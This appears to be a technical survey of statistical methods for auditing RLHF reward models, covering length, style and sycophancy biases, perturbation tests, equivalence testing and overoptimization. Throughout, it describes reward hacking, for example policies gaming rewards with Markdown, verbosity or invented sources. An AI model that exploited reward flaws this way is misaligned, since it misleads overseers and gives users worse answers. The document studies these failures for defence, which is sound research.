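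A multiaccuracy audit cannot detect errors outside C, or errors that cancel between levels of confidence. If people choose the response the model favours 80% of the time when it predicts 90%, and 70% of the time when it predicts 60%, the average error over equal numbers of such pairs is zero. Multicalibration, a stricter condition from 2018, requires small errors at each level of prediction. For a reward model, the correction also has to be made to the scores of individual responses, because correcting only the pairwise probabilities may create cycles that no scores can produce.

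### When a correlation is not an error

Reports of length bias often start from a correlation between length and score. *PIKA* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.31 over 5,000 prompts with five responses each. The reward model picked the longest response for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% by chance. *PIKA* interprets this as a sign that length was not the dominant factor. However, determining whether the model gives length too much weight, too little or the right amount would also require human choices on the same responses.

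Longer responses are often better. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares outputs built to differ in quality, the longer output was the better one in 99.3% of the human comparisons. A perfect reward model would therefore score the longer output higher on almost all of those pairs. A regression could hardly separate the effects of length and quality on the reward, because the longer output is almost never the worse one. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a method for removing length bias but leaves open whether the correlation between length and reward should be zero.

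Correlations over many prompts have a second weakness. A shift in scores that depends only on the prompt can create a correlation with length if it raises scores on prompts that call for long answers, even though it doesn't change which response to a prompt scores higher. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that the usual regression of scores on features has this defect and give a version that such shifts don't affect.

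The correlation between reward and length can even have the opposite sign to the model's error. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a verbose correct answer (477 words). An older model based on DeBERTa chose the correct answer over the incorrect one more often when the correct answer was verbose. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was verbose, so they penalised verbosity. Skywork-Llama-8B was one of these, yet its scores on the varied responses of RewardBench 2 had a positive correlation of 0.27 with length. Correcting for that correlation would have increased the penalty on verbose answers.

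### Measured effects of length, style and sycophancy

Comparing models with people on the same pairs is more informative. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 queries and used a language model to write two responses that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models trained on the same public data scored it.

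The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs overall, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. On average, the presence of the feature correlated at 0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. A difference in scale cannot explain these disagreements, because rescaling never changes which response scores higher.

A preference for a feature was again a poor guide to error. The most striking preference across reward models and language-model judges was for lists, which they chose in 89.5% of pairs. But people liked lists too, and the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs. For sycophancy, reward models and people chose the flattering response at similar rates but disagreed on about 40% of pairs, which a comparison of average rates would have missed.

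Part of the 39.4% must be noise in the human votes. If 60% of people prefer one response, a majority of three will pick the other one 35% of the time, and a perfect reward model would then appear wrong. The figures for jargon and vagueness are too high for this noise to explain. Those for length and sycophancy are harder to interpret without knowing how often two panels of three people would agree.

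Fein and colleagues used correct answers as the standard, which avoids this noise but limits the study to questions with known answers. They found these effects besides length:

| Test | Result across the five reward models |
|---|---|
| A correct answer begins with an expression of doubt | Accuracy falls by 22.6% on average |
| The user suggests a wrong answer | Models favour the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time |
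| The user suggests the right answer | Models favour the right answer 60% to 99.6% of the time |
| Correlation of scores with the writing style of particular language models | About 0.1 on average, 0.2 to 0.4 for some styles |

The second and third rows include only questions that a model answered correctly without a suggestion, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the errors. They also show why one coefficient for "agrees with the user" would be a poor test of sycophancy. Agreement is right when the user is right, so the regression needs a separate term for cases where the user is wrong. Fein and colleagues tried to remove sycophancy by deleting a single direction from the networks' internal features, but this could not reduce harmful agreement without reducing helpful agreement or causing other problems. The same method did reduce the errors from length and hedging.

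The last row is weaker evidence because Fein and colleagues did not compare the scores with human choices on the same responses. They treat the correlation with style as contamination, but some language models may simply write better responses.

The human baseline for length preference can vary a lot between languages. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gave 2,205 response pairs in seven languages to human annotators and to twelve language-model judges, which often do a similar job to reward models. Counting ties as half, the judges preferred the longer response 64.9% of the time and people 60.2%. Ten of the twelve judges favoured length more than people did, with the largest gap, 11.3 points, for GPT-4o-mini. The judges favoured the longer response most often in Hindi, at 74.2%, but people did so 77.0% of the time, so the judges on average underrated length in the language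 where they seemed most biased towards it.

These differences in rates also confound length bias with reliability. A judge that often guesses will choose the longer response close to 50% of the time, so it will appear biased against length wherever people favour it. The annotators' ties are better evidence of length bias. When people called a pair equal and a judge did not, the judge chose the longer response 68.7% of the time.

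A statistically significant coefficient can have little effect on accuracy. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* regressed reward models' choices on the difference in length between the two texts. On questions about which situation is more pleasant, every model favoured the longer text, by 0.07 to 0.14 in log odds per token, with p-values below 0.001. Yet the models' accuracy at equal length was within 0.03 of their ordinary accuracy.

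If the auditor finds an error and subtracts its estimated effect from the scores, the same linear test will automatically pass on the same data. Lamparth and colleagues show that training can shift the problem elsewhere. They trained a small Llama model with GRPO on a Skywork reward, with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened the responses, but it also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. An auditor should therefore collect new comparisons on the trained policy's own responses and check the residuals for several features, including ones the correction did not target.

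## Testing changes that should not affect the score

The regression on held-out votes needs labels from people who follow the intended standard, and those labels are expensive. A perturbation test replaces most of them with a single judgement that a particular change is irrelevant to the intended objective. The auditor makes that change to a prompt or a response, for example by adding a stray web link to the question, and scores the responses again. If the model's preferences change, something irrelevant is influencing them.

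The judgement that a change should not affect the score is an exclusion restriction, like the assumption that a later reward's value does not depend on the delay. If the change does matter to people, a correct reward model will fail the test.

### Which text to change

In *reWordBench* (2025), Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues run many such tests by applying 28 transformations to the benchmark RewardBench. They suggest that an ideal model would give nearly the same score before and after a change that preserves meaning. This standard is stricter than most uses require. If adding a web link to the prompt lowers every response's score by 2 points, the shift depends only on the prompt and does not affect best-of-n selection. Wu and colleagues mainly compare rankings, because a change such as putting quotation marks around a response may deserve a slightly lower score, but the better response should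 still win if both are changed the same way.

In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution puts its answer in a LaTeX box, while every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats could lower a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Among seven tested models that output a score directly, the most accurate on the original data lost its lead after 18 of the 28 transformations.

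However, changing both responses in the same way can hide a simple bias. Suppose a reward model adds 3 points to any response with Markdown formatting. Putting both responses into Markdown raises both scores by 3 and leaves the margin between them unchanged, so the model passes the test. But a policy trained on this reward controls its own formatting, and it will learn to use Markdown for the extra 3 points.

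To detect this bonus, the auditor has to change the style of one response at a time. The benchmark *RM-Bench* (2024) allows this. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the benchmark has each response in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown) and pairs every style of the better response with every style of the worse one. If a reward model adds 1 point for better content and 3 for Markdown, it always scores the better response higher when the styles match, but always scores it lower when only the worse response has Markdown.

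### Reward Auditor

Zang, Wei and colleagues turn perturbation into a formal hypothesis test in *Reward Auditor* (2026). It has six steps.

1. Take N pairs in which one response is known to be better, and compute the model's confidence in it, M = σ(margin).
2. Apply one perturbation to every pair and compute the new confidence, M′.
3. Subtract to get D = M − M′, which is positive if confidence fell.
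4. Compute t, the mean of D divided by its standard error (the standard deviation of D over √N).
5. Flip the sign of each D at random, recompute t, and repeat this B times. If c of the results are at least as large as the original t, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1).
6. Compute the effect size d, the mean of D divided by its standard deviation. The model fails if the p-value is below the chosen level and d is above a tolerance set by the auditor.

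Under the null hypothesis, the perturbation has no systematic effect, so a fall of 0.08 on some pair was as likely as a rise of 0.08. The auditor can therefore flip the sign of any pair's difference. For example, if five pairs have differences of 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.03 and −0.01, there are 32 ways to assign the signs. Only two give a t-statistic at least as large as the observed one: the original assignment and the one that makes all five positive. The exact p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. With hundreds of pairs there are too many assignments to list, so the auditor samples them at random.

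Zang and colleagues apply ten perturbations. Five alter the prompt by adding quotation marks, spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link or typing errors. The other five alter the response by substituting synonyms, expanding it, adding Markdown structure, translating it, or both translating and restructuring it.

### Controlling false discoveries

A flawless model that takes ten independent tests at the 5% level has a 40% chance of failing at least one. Across 26 such models, an auditor should expect 13 false alarms in 260 tests.

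The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of rejections that are mistaken. The auditor sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/L, and rejects the first k null hypotheses. Suppose the ten p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030, 0.041 and four above 0.1. With α = 0.05, the thresholds rise from 0.005 to 0.050 in steps of 0.005. The fourth p-value is the last one below its threshold, 0.020, so the auditor rejects four null hypotheses. Without correction, the auditor would reject six.

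Zang and colleagues use a variant that divides each threshold by an estimated probability that the null hypothesis is true. If response changes seem to do harm more often than prompt changes, tests of response changes get more lenient thresholds. This increases power, but the accompanying theorem gives only a weak guarantee for so few tests. For ten tests at α = 0.05, its upper bound on the false discovery rate is above 0.38 even in the most favourable case. The ordinary procedure keeps the rate at or below α if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a certain sense. For ten tests with any kind of dependence, running it at α/2.93 keeps the rate at or below α.

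### Results for 26 reward models

Zang and colleagues report that 21 of the 26 models failed on the chat questions of *RM-Bench*. Their results table shows at least one significant fall in confidence for 22 models, 15 of which had significant falls for both prompt changes and response changes. Translation significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models, and synonyms significantly lowered that of 20. The largest effect sizes were 0.74 for translation and 0.45 for synonyms.

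The models had far fewer failures on mathematics and code, which the researchers interpret as robustness in objective domains. But a model that scores correct and faulty proofs about the same has a confidence near 50% before and after any change, so it would pass too. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which rephrases the instructions given to reward models for robots, makes the general point that a model can be robust to paraphrase and still be systematically wrong. An auditor should therefore report the model's original accuracy beside every perturbation result.

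The test is also one-sided, counting only falls in confidence as failures. Zang and colleagues chose this because a perturbation that raises confidence does not pose the kind of risk they are looking for. But an auditor asking whether formatting affects preferences can learn as much from a large rise as from a large fall. On prompts that a model should refuse, adding structure to the responses gave one model an effect size of −1.89. This rise was larger in magnitude than any of the falls on chat questions, but the test does not count it as a failure.

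To test whether failures matter for training, the researchers picked five reward models with low risk scores and five with high ones. With each, they trained two policies from the same starting model, one on clean data and one with perturbed prompts and responses. GPT-5 compared the two policies' answers and was told to ignore style, length and language. The rank correlation between a reward model's risk score and the win rate of its perturbed policy was −0.88. The correlation was only −0.26 when they used the change in accuracy under perturbation instead of the risk score.

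Choosing models from the two extremes makes a strong correlation more likely. If all five high-risk models did worse than all five low-risk ones, but the order within each group was random, the rank correlation would still average −0.76. The result is good evidence that very high and very low scores predict different outcomes, but much weaker evidence about models in between. The comparison with accuracy is also uneven, because the researchers did not choose the models for extreme changes in accuracy.

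### Why the risk score depends on scale

Adding a shift that depends only on the prompt cannot affect *Reward Auditor*'s result, but rescaling can. If a perturbation lowers a margin from 4 to 3, confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.95, a drop of 0.03. Halving all the model's scores leaves its ranking of responses unchanged, but the same perturbation then lowers the margin from 2 to 1.5 and confidence from 0.88 to 0.82, a drop of 0.06.

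Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't correct for halving the scores. It cancels only a factor that multiplies all the differences equally, but halving the scores enlarges some differences and shrinks others, because the sigmoid function σ is steep near zero and flat at large margins. The next table shows a perturbation that weakens the model's preference on 50 easy pairs and slightly improves it on 50 close ones.

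| | Margin before and after | Fall in confidence | Fall in confidence, scores halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy pairs | 4 to 3 | 0.029 | 0.063 |
| 50 close pairs | 0 to 0.25 | −0.062 | −0.031 |
| Mean | 2 to 1.625 | −0.016 | 0.016 |
| Effect size d | | −0.36 | 0.34 |

With the original scores, average confidence rises and the model passes easily. Halving the scores makes average confidence fall and the model fail, with a p-value below 0.001, even though halving doesn't affect best-of-n selection or GRPO.

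This also makes the 26 models hard to compare, because they compute their scores in different ways. Some output a score from a linear layer, some are DPO models whose implicit rewards are proportional to β, and some are language models whose score is the log probability of naming a response as the winner. Their risk scores may differ partly because their reward scales differ.

Scale matters, however, if a developer will train with a fixed KL coefficient β. A natural measure is then σ(margin/β), the probability that the optimal policy chooses the better response when the reference model produces only two responses, each equally often. *Reward Auditor*'s confidence is this measure with β = 1.

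### Statistics that survive rescaling

The simplest fix is to run the same sign-flip test on the margins instead of the confidences. Halving the scores then halves every difference, so the effect size in the example stays at 0.60 at any scale.

Other statistics stay the same under a wider range of transformations. The table assumes that any factor applied to a prompt's scores is the same before and after the perturbation.

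| Statistic | Shift that depends only on the prompt | One positive factor for all scores | Separate positive factor for each prompt | Monotone transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size of the change in confidence | Unchanged | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Effect size of the change in margin | Unchanged | Unchanged | Can change | Can change |
| Mean margin afterwards, as a share of the mean before | Unchanged | Unchanged | Can change | Can change |
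| Share of pairs whose margin falls | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Can change |
| Accuracy before and after | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The usual paired test for a change in accuracy is Quinn McNemar's, from 1947. It uses only the pairs whose ranking flips. If 12 go from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right, the statistic is (12 − 3)²/(12 + 3) = 5.4, with a p-value of 0.02. Because the test depends only on rankings, it ignores a margin that falls from 4 to 0.1.

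An auditor also needs a measure of severity, and the paired effect size, d, is a poor one because it measures consistency. A perturbation that lowers margins by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01, has an effect size of 1, while one that lowers them by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 4, has an effect size of 0.25. The effect size also adds little to the p-value, because t = d√N, so d and t rank perturbations in the same order when they share the same pairs. The share of the mean margin that remains, 81% in the example, is easier to interpret, provided the mean margin before the change is well above zero.

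### Does the rewrite preserve what people value?

Adding a random username to a question clearly should not affect the score. Rewriting a whole response is more likely to change its quality, and the two perturbations that did the most damage in Zang and colleagues' audit both rewrite the whole response.

The worse chat responses in *RM-Bench* are good responses with factual errors inserted. If a rewriter corrects the error, the two responses become equally good, so the margin should shrink. In one of *Reward Auditor*'s examples of synonym replacement, the original describes a Danish pork dish as "roast beef", and the rewrite leaves the mistake out. Rewriting can also introduce errors. In *Reward Auditor*'s example of a longer response, the original correctly works out that the 23rd of a month beginning on a Monday is a Tuesday, but the expanded version says Wednesday.

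Even rare repairs can produce a result like the published ones. Suppose a perfect reward model is tested on rewrites that remove the error in one pair out of ten and change nothing in the rest. If confidence falls by the same amount in each repaired pair, the effect size is √(0.1/0.9) = 0.33, whatever that amount is. Half of the 26 models had effect sizes between 0.30 and 0.45 for synonyms. Finding out how much of that comes from repairs requires reading the rewrites.

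Whether translation is a harmless perturbation depends on who the users are. *Reward Auditor* gives the example of translating an English answer into Chinese. A bilingual reader should still prefer the accurate answer by as much as before, but someone who reads only English can use neither answer, so a smaller margin is correct for that person.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their transformations may not preserve meaning exactly. For a few, including repeated translation and word deletion, they required a minimum similarity between the original and the result. Such a filter removes badly garbled text but could easily keep a rewrite that only changes "Tuesday" to "Wednesday". A better check is to have people compare a random sample of originals and rewrites without knowing which is which, and to repeat the test on the pairs they judge equivalent.

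### Rewriting twice

Even a rewriter that follows instructions tends to make other changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) address this in *RATE*, a method for measuring how much one attribute of a response affects its reward. In their example, a reward model gives a score of −7.6 to a film review that is full of typing errors and starts with a vowel. When GPT-4o is asked only to make the review start with a consonant, it also corrects the spelling, and the score rises to −5.6. Comparing the two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points.

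*RATE* asks the rewriter to change the attribute back and compares the two rewritten versions. The second rewrite starts with a vowel again, has correct spelling and scores −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero. For responses that have the attribute at first, the estimate is the average of

r(x, rewritten twice) − r(x, rewritten once)

and for those that lack it, the sign is reversed. A prompt-only shift does not affect the estimate, and dividing it by a standard deviation of the rewards makes it independent of scale.

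Reber and colleagues tested this by adding typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. As they added more errors, the estimates from single rewrites and from a plain comparison of averages moved further from zero, while *RATE*'s stayed close to it. On ordinary datasets, *RATE* also estimated much smaller effects of length than the plain comparison did, which suggests that some reported length bias comes from other differences between long and short responses.

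The method is provably unbiased if the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their influence on the reward simply adds to that of everything else. The first assumption could easily fail for length if expanding a response introduces mistakes and shortening it does not. For a response that starts out short, the mistake enters in the first rewrite and may survive the second, in which case its effect cancels when the two rewrites are compared. For a response that starts out long, the mistake enters only in the second rewrite and biases the estimate. The auditor should therefore compute separate estimates for the two groups. A gap between them may come from this bias or from a real asymmetry in the reward model, and reading the rewrites can help tell which.

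*RATE* measures an effect on the reward but does not determine whether the effect is an error. Bharadwaj and colleagues used its double rewrites to build response pairs for comparing models with people. They tested both reward models and language models acting as judges. The language models preferred the more flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### Training on the perturbations

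Developers can also use altered responses to repair a reward model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) inserts a suspected bias, such as a superficial feature the model seems to reward, into the worse response of each pair, then retrains the model to keep preferring the better response. As with a correction for length, repeating the same test afterwards gives little evidence that the repair worked, so the auditor needs perturbations that the developer did not use.

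Wu and colleagues trained a reward model with a penalty on the squared difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase, then tested it on all their transformations. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, the average gap between accuracy on the original and transformed questions fell from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points, with most of the improvement on transformations other than paraphrase. But accuracy on the transformed questions rose by only 3.6 points, from 54.1% to 57.7%. The rest of the reduction came from lower accuracy on the original questions, which fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. Some of the original accuracy may have come from quirks of the benchmark, as the researchers suspect, but measuring only the gap would make the penalty look about twice as effective as it was.

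## Judging whether a detected error matters

Suppose an auditor checks 100,000 fresh pairs and finds that labellers choose the first response half a percentage point less often than the reward model predicts. If the predictions are near 50%, chance alone would typically move that share by only 0.16 points, so z ≈ 3.2 and the p-value is about 0.002. The error is almost certainly real, but it may be too small to matter. With 1,000 pairs, the same half point gives z ≈ 0.3, and the auditor can't distinguish it from chance.

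### Equivalence testing

Equivalence testing removes the advantage that a small sample gives a model in an ordinary test. Its null hypothesis is that the error is at least as large as a margin chosen in advance, and the auditor must reject this hypothesis before calling the model good enough.

The usual procedure is a pair of one-sided tests, which Donald Schuirmann published in 1987 for comparing drugs. With a margin of 1 percentage point, one test checks whether the data rule out a deviation of +1 point or more, and the other checks whether they rule out a deviation of −1 point or less. Both tests reject at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −1 and +1.

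| Pairs | Estimated deviation | 90% interval | Shown to differ from zero? | Shown to be within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | −2.1 to 3.1 | No | No |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.24 to 0.76 | Yes | Yes |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 1.74 to 2.26 | Yes | No |

In the second row, the error is statistically significant but demonstrably small. An auditor needs about 21,000 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the error is small when the true deviation is zero.

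A serious error can occur even when the average deviation is small. An average of half a point could come from a deviation of half a point on every pair, or from 50 points on 1% of the pairs and none on the rest.

### Tying the margin to regret

The margin should come from the loss that the developer will accept. With a reference reward, a regret bound based on reward distances could supply it. Without one, a simpler argument works if the auditor can bound the error on every response. Suppose the learned score is within ε of the intended one everywhere, after removing harmless differences. Then

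true value of the best policy ≤ its learned value + ε ≤ learned value of the trained policy + ε ≤ true value of the trained policy + 2ε

The middle step holds because training maximises the learned value. Regret is therefore at most 2ε. The argument also works if both values include the same KL penalty.

If the only error is a bonus of b points for long responses, subtracting b/2 from every score leaves errors of b/2 in either direction, so regret is at most b. For the length coefficient of 0.44 in the earlier regression, regret is therefore at most 0.44 points, and at that gap people would prefer the better policy's response about 61% of the time. A developer who accepts a regret of 0.1 points, which corresponds to a 52.5% preference for the better policy's response, can use 0.1 as the equivalence margin for the coefficient. The regression's 1,000 pairs gave a standard error of 0.11. If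 the true coefficient is zero, showing that it lies within the margin would take about 10,000 pairs.

The bonus changes behaviour more when β is smaller. At the KL-regularised optimum, it multiplies the odds of a long response by exp(b/β), which is 1.6 at β = 1 and 81 at β = 0.1.

This assumes that the error is equally small on every response. A regression only estimates the average error over the test pairs, and optimisation may produce responses very different from those in the pairs.

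### How a rare flaw takes over

Suppose that 1% of a language model's responses exploit a flaw in the reward model, perhaps by citing invented sources. The reward model scores these responses highest, although people like them least. If it ranks everything else correctly, it errs only on pairs with exactly one of these responses. Such pairs make up 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%, of random pairs, so its accuracy is still about 98%.

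| How the system chooses a response | Chance that it is flawed |
|---|---|
| At random | 1% |
| Best of 16 | 15% |
| Best of 64 | 47% |
| Best of 256 | 92% |
| KL-regularised optimum, β = 1 | 2.7% |
| KL-regularised optimum, β = 0.2 | 60% |
| KL-regularised optimum, β = 0.1 | 99.6% |

Best-of-n returns a flawed response whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The last three rows assume that all other responses have the same score and that flawed responses score 1 point higher.

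An even rarer flaw may not appear in the test sample at all. If one response in 10,000 is flawed, a sample of 1,000 random pairs has an 82% chance of containing no flawed responses. Yet at β = 0.1, the optimal policy would produce flawed responses 69% of the time.

### Low average error with high regret

A reward model can fit its training data closely and still produce a policy with high regret, as Fluri and co-authors warn in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) quantify a version of this problem for choosing a response to one prompt. They define ε as the reward model's root mean squared error over the base model's responses. They define the coverage C of a target policy as the average, over the target's responses, of each response's probability under the target divided by its probability under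 the base model. If the target always gives a response that the base model produces 1% of the time, C is 100.

They prove that for any selection method there is a case with these values in which it loses at least ¼ · √C · ε compared with the target. With C = 100 and ε = 0.1, that loss is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.05 against such a target would require an error below 0.02, and even that may not be enough.

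Best-of-n can also raise the mean squared error on the selected responses by up to a factor of n, because it makes any response at most n times as likely as before. Increasing n makes the sample more likely to contain a good response, but it also raises this limit on the error. Even with the best n, the upper bound on regret shrinks only as ε to the power 2/3, so cutting ε by a factor of eight cuts the bound by a factor of four.

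A KL penalty does not solve the problem, because it grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely a response becomes. Always giving the flawed 1% of responses incurs a penalty of log(100) = 4.6, and exploiting a one-in-a-million flaw incurs just 13.8. The χ² divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2, is 49.5 in the first case and about 500,000 in the second. Huang and colleagues prove that a selection method based on χ² achieves the best possible rate if its strength is well chosen, and they cite earlier work showing that the KL-regularised optimum can miss that rate whatever the value of β. On school mathematics problems, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while their method's accuracy did not decline.

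Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found that the effect of a KL penalty depends on how often extreme errors occur. If the share of responses scoring above t is 1/t², one in 100 million scores above 10,000. A policy that raises this share to one in 1,000 gains about 10 points on average, with a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.01. If the share falls exponentially, as e^(−t), the same change requires a KL divergence of about 10. When errors are heavy-tailed, as in the first case, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average scores while staying arbitrarily close to the base model and being no more useful. When errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty improves the optimal policy without limit, provided that true quality is also light-tailed and has no upper bound.

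The scores of the two reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. But independence matters as much as the tails. In the example with the 1% flaw, the errors are bounded, so their tails are as light as possible, yet the policy still fails because the errors raise the scores of exactly the worst responses. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes another way this failure can arise, in which a spurious feature accompanies quality in the preference data but not in deployment.

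### Errors among the best responses

Two reward models can have the same accuracy but make errors that differ greatly in how much harm they do. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive a formula for the KL-regularised optimum when the learned score is a rearrangement of the true one. They assume that true rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, so a response's reward is also its chance of beating a random response from the base model.

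Suppose one reward model reverses the order of the best 40% of responses and another reverses the worst 40%. Each gets 16% of random pairs wrong. At β = 0.1, a policy trained on a perfect reward model beats the base model 90% of the time. The first error lowers this to 69%, while the second lowers it by only 0.05 percentage points. The policy's KL divergence from the base model is 1.3 in all three cases, so monitoring it would not reveal the difference.

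Their experiments support this. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with scoring rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote. On general prompts, the model's win rate against a stronger model was 31.3% with the initial rubrics and 39.7% with rubrics that GPT-4.1 had refined by comparing several excellent, varied responses. But GPT-4.1 also judged the results, so part of the improvement may reflect its preferences.

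### Learning speed

Regret at the optimum matters less if training stops long before reaching it. Razin and colleagues show that training before that point can be slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own responses. Cutting this variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer.

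They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model and six reward models adjusted to a common scale. One reward model had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11, and it raised the true reward much more slowly than the others, whose variances ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. After one epoch, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance, −0.51 for accuracy on a standard dataset, and 0.94 for the average of variance and a broader accuracy measure. During the first epochs, training on one of the learned rewards worked better than training directly on the true reward. With longer training, however, the true reward levelled off sooner under learned rewards and could fall.

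An error can also speed up learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple policy in which a response's log weight grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.8, so the best and mediocre responses have advantages of 1.8 and 1.6. The mediocre response's log weight initially grows about nine times as fast as the best one's, and the policy can get stuck on it. Wrongly giving the mediocre response a reward of −1 prevents this. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start.

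They also prove that, for a fixed amount of training, errors on sufficiently improbable responses have little effect. This is consistent with the example of the rare flaw, because the probability below which this holds shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. A rare flaw may therefore do no harm in a short run and dominate a long one.

### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

Benchmarks predict best-of-n results much better than they predict training results. Across 113 reward models, *RewardBench 2* scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on seven tests when each model picked the best of 16 responses. For training with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, the scores were only a rough guide, as described earlier. PPO results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used for PPO, even if its benchmark score was high.

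Earlier work had already cast doubt on whether reward model accuracy predicts policy performance. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive link between the two, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that top models' scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of training policies on them. The correlation is still weak in newer benchmarks. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n and 0.37 with PPO. Two older datasets adapted for the same purpose reached at most 0.14.

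Shang and colleagues tried to improve the accuracy metric by not counting a wrong ranking as an error if the worse response scores below the policy's average, since training would not push the policy towards that response. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

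*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write an explanation before choosing the better response. Two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within 0.6 percentage points of each other on three benchmarks. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved steadily, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed while its reward kept rising. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with an explanation that did not match the reference, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

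Across the seven reward models, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with policy performance, while the share of pairs with both the right choice and the right reason had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. Much of that difference comes from one model, RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores of the other six give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Accuracy was therefore a fair guide to policy performance among the reward models that worked, but it did not identify the one that failed.

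### How far to optimise

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, produced the classic curves of this failure. To avoid collecting huge numbers of human labels, they let a "gold" reward model stand in for people and trained smaller models on its choices. As optimisation continued, the gold reward rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve was

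R = d(a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are fitted constants. By this formula, the peak comes at about 37% of the distance d at which the whole gain has disappeared. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and related methods.

The early work did not establish how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

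√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence the developer allows. They prove this for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards. They then trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model and measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach. For their smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, against 57.1% for M itself. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, though for larger reward models the square root fitted significantly better.

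If this holds more widely, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. The formula does not give the right starting level, which depends on how well comparisons from one prompt carry over to others. It is also untested with human labels or with policies trained by reinforcement learning, so a developer still has to measure where the peak is.

### Choosing test data near the optimised policy

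A standard benchmark contains responses from many language models, but during training a reward model scores only the current policy's responses. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, a reward model trained entirely on a standard dataset was 76% accurate on that dataset and 59% accurate on the policy's responses. One trained entirely on the policy's responses was 63% accurate on the dataset and 66% accurate on the policy's responses. The first would have ranked higher on the benchmark, but reward models of that kind worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking. An auditor should therefore start with the developer's prompts and the policy the developer will train.

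Random responses from that policy are still not enough, because optimisation favours the highest-scoring responses. For each of 200 prompts, the auditor can sample 256 responses and ask people to compare the highest-scoring one with a randomly chosen one. In the example with the 1% flaw, about 184 of the top-scoring responses would be flawed, and people would reject nearly all of them. Among 200 pairs of randomly chosen responses, only about four would contain exactly one flawed response. The auditor can repeat the comparison using the highest-scoring response from subsets of 4, 16 and 64 of the same samples, to find the subset size beyond which people no longer prefer the top-scoring response more often.

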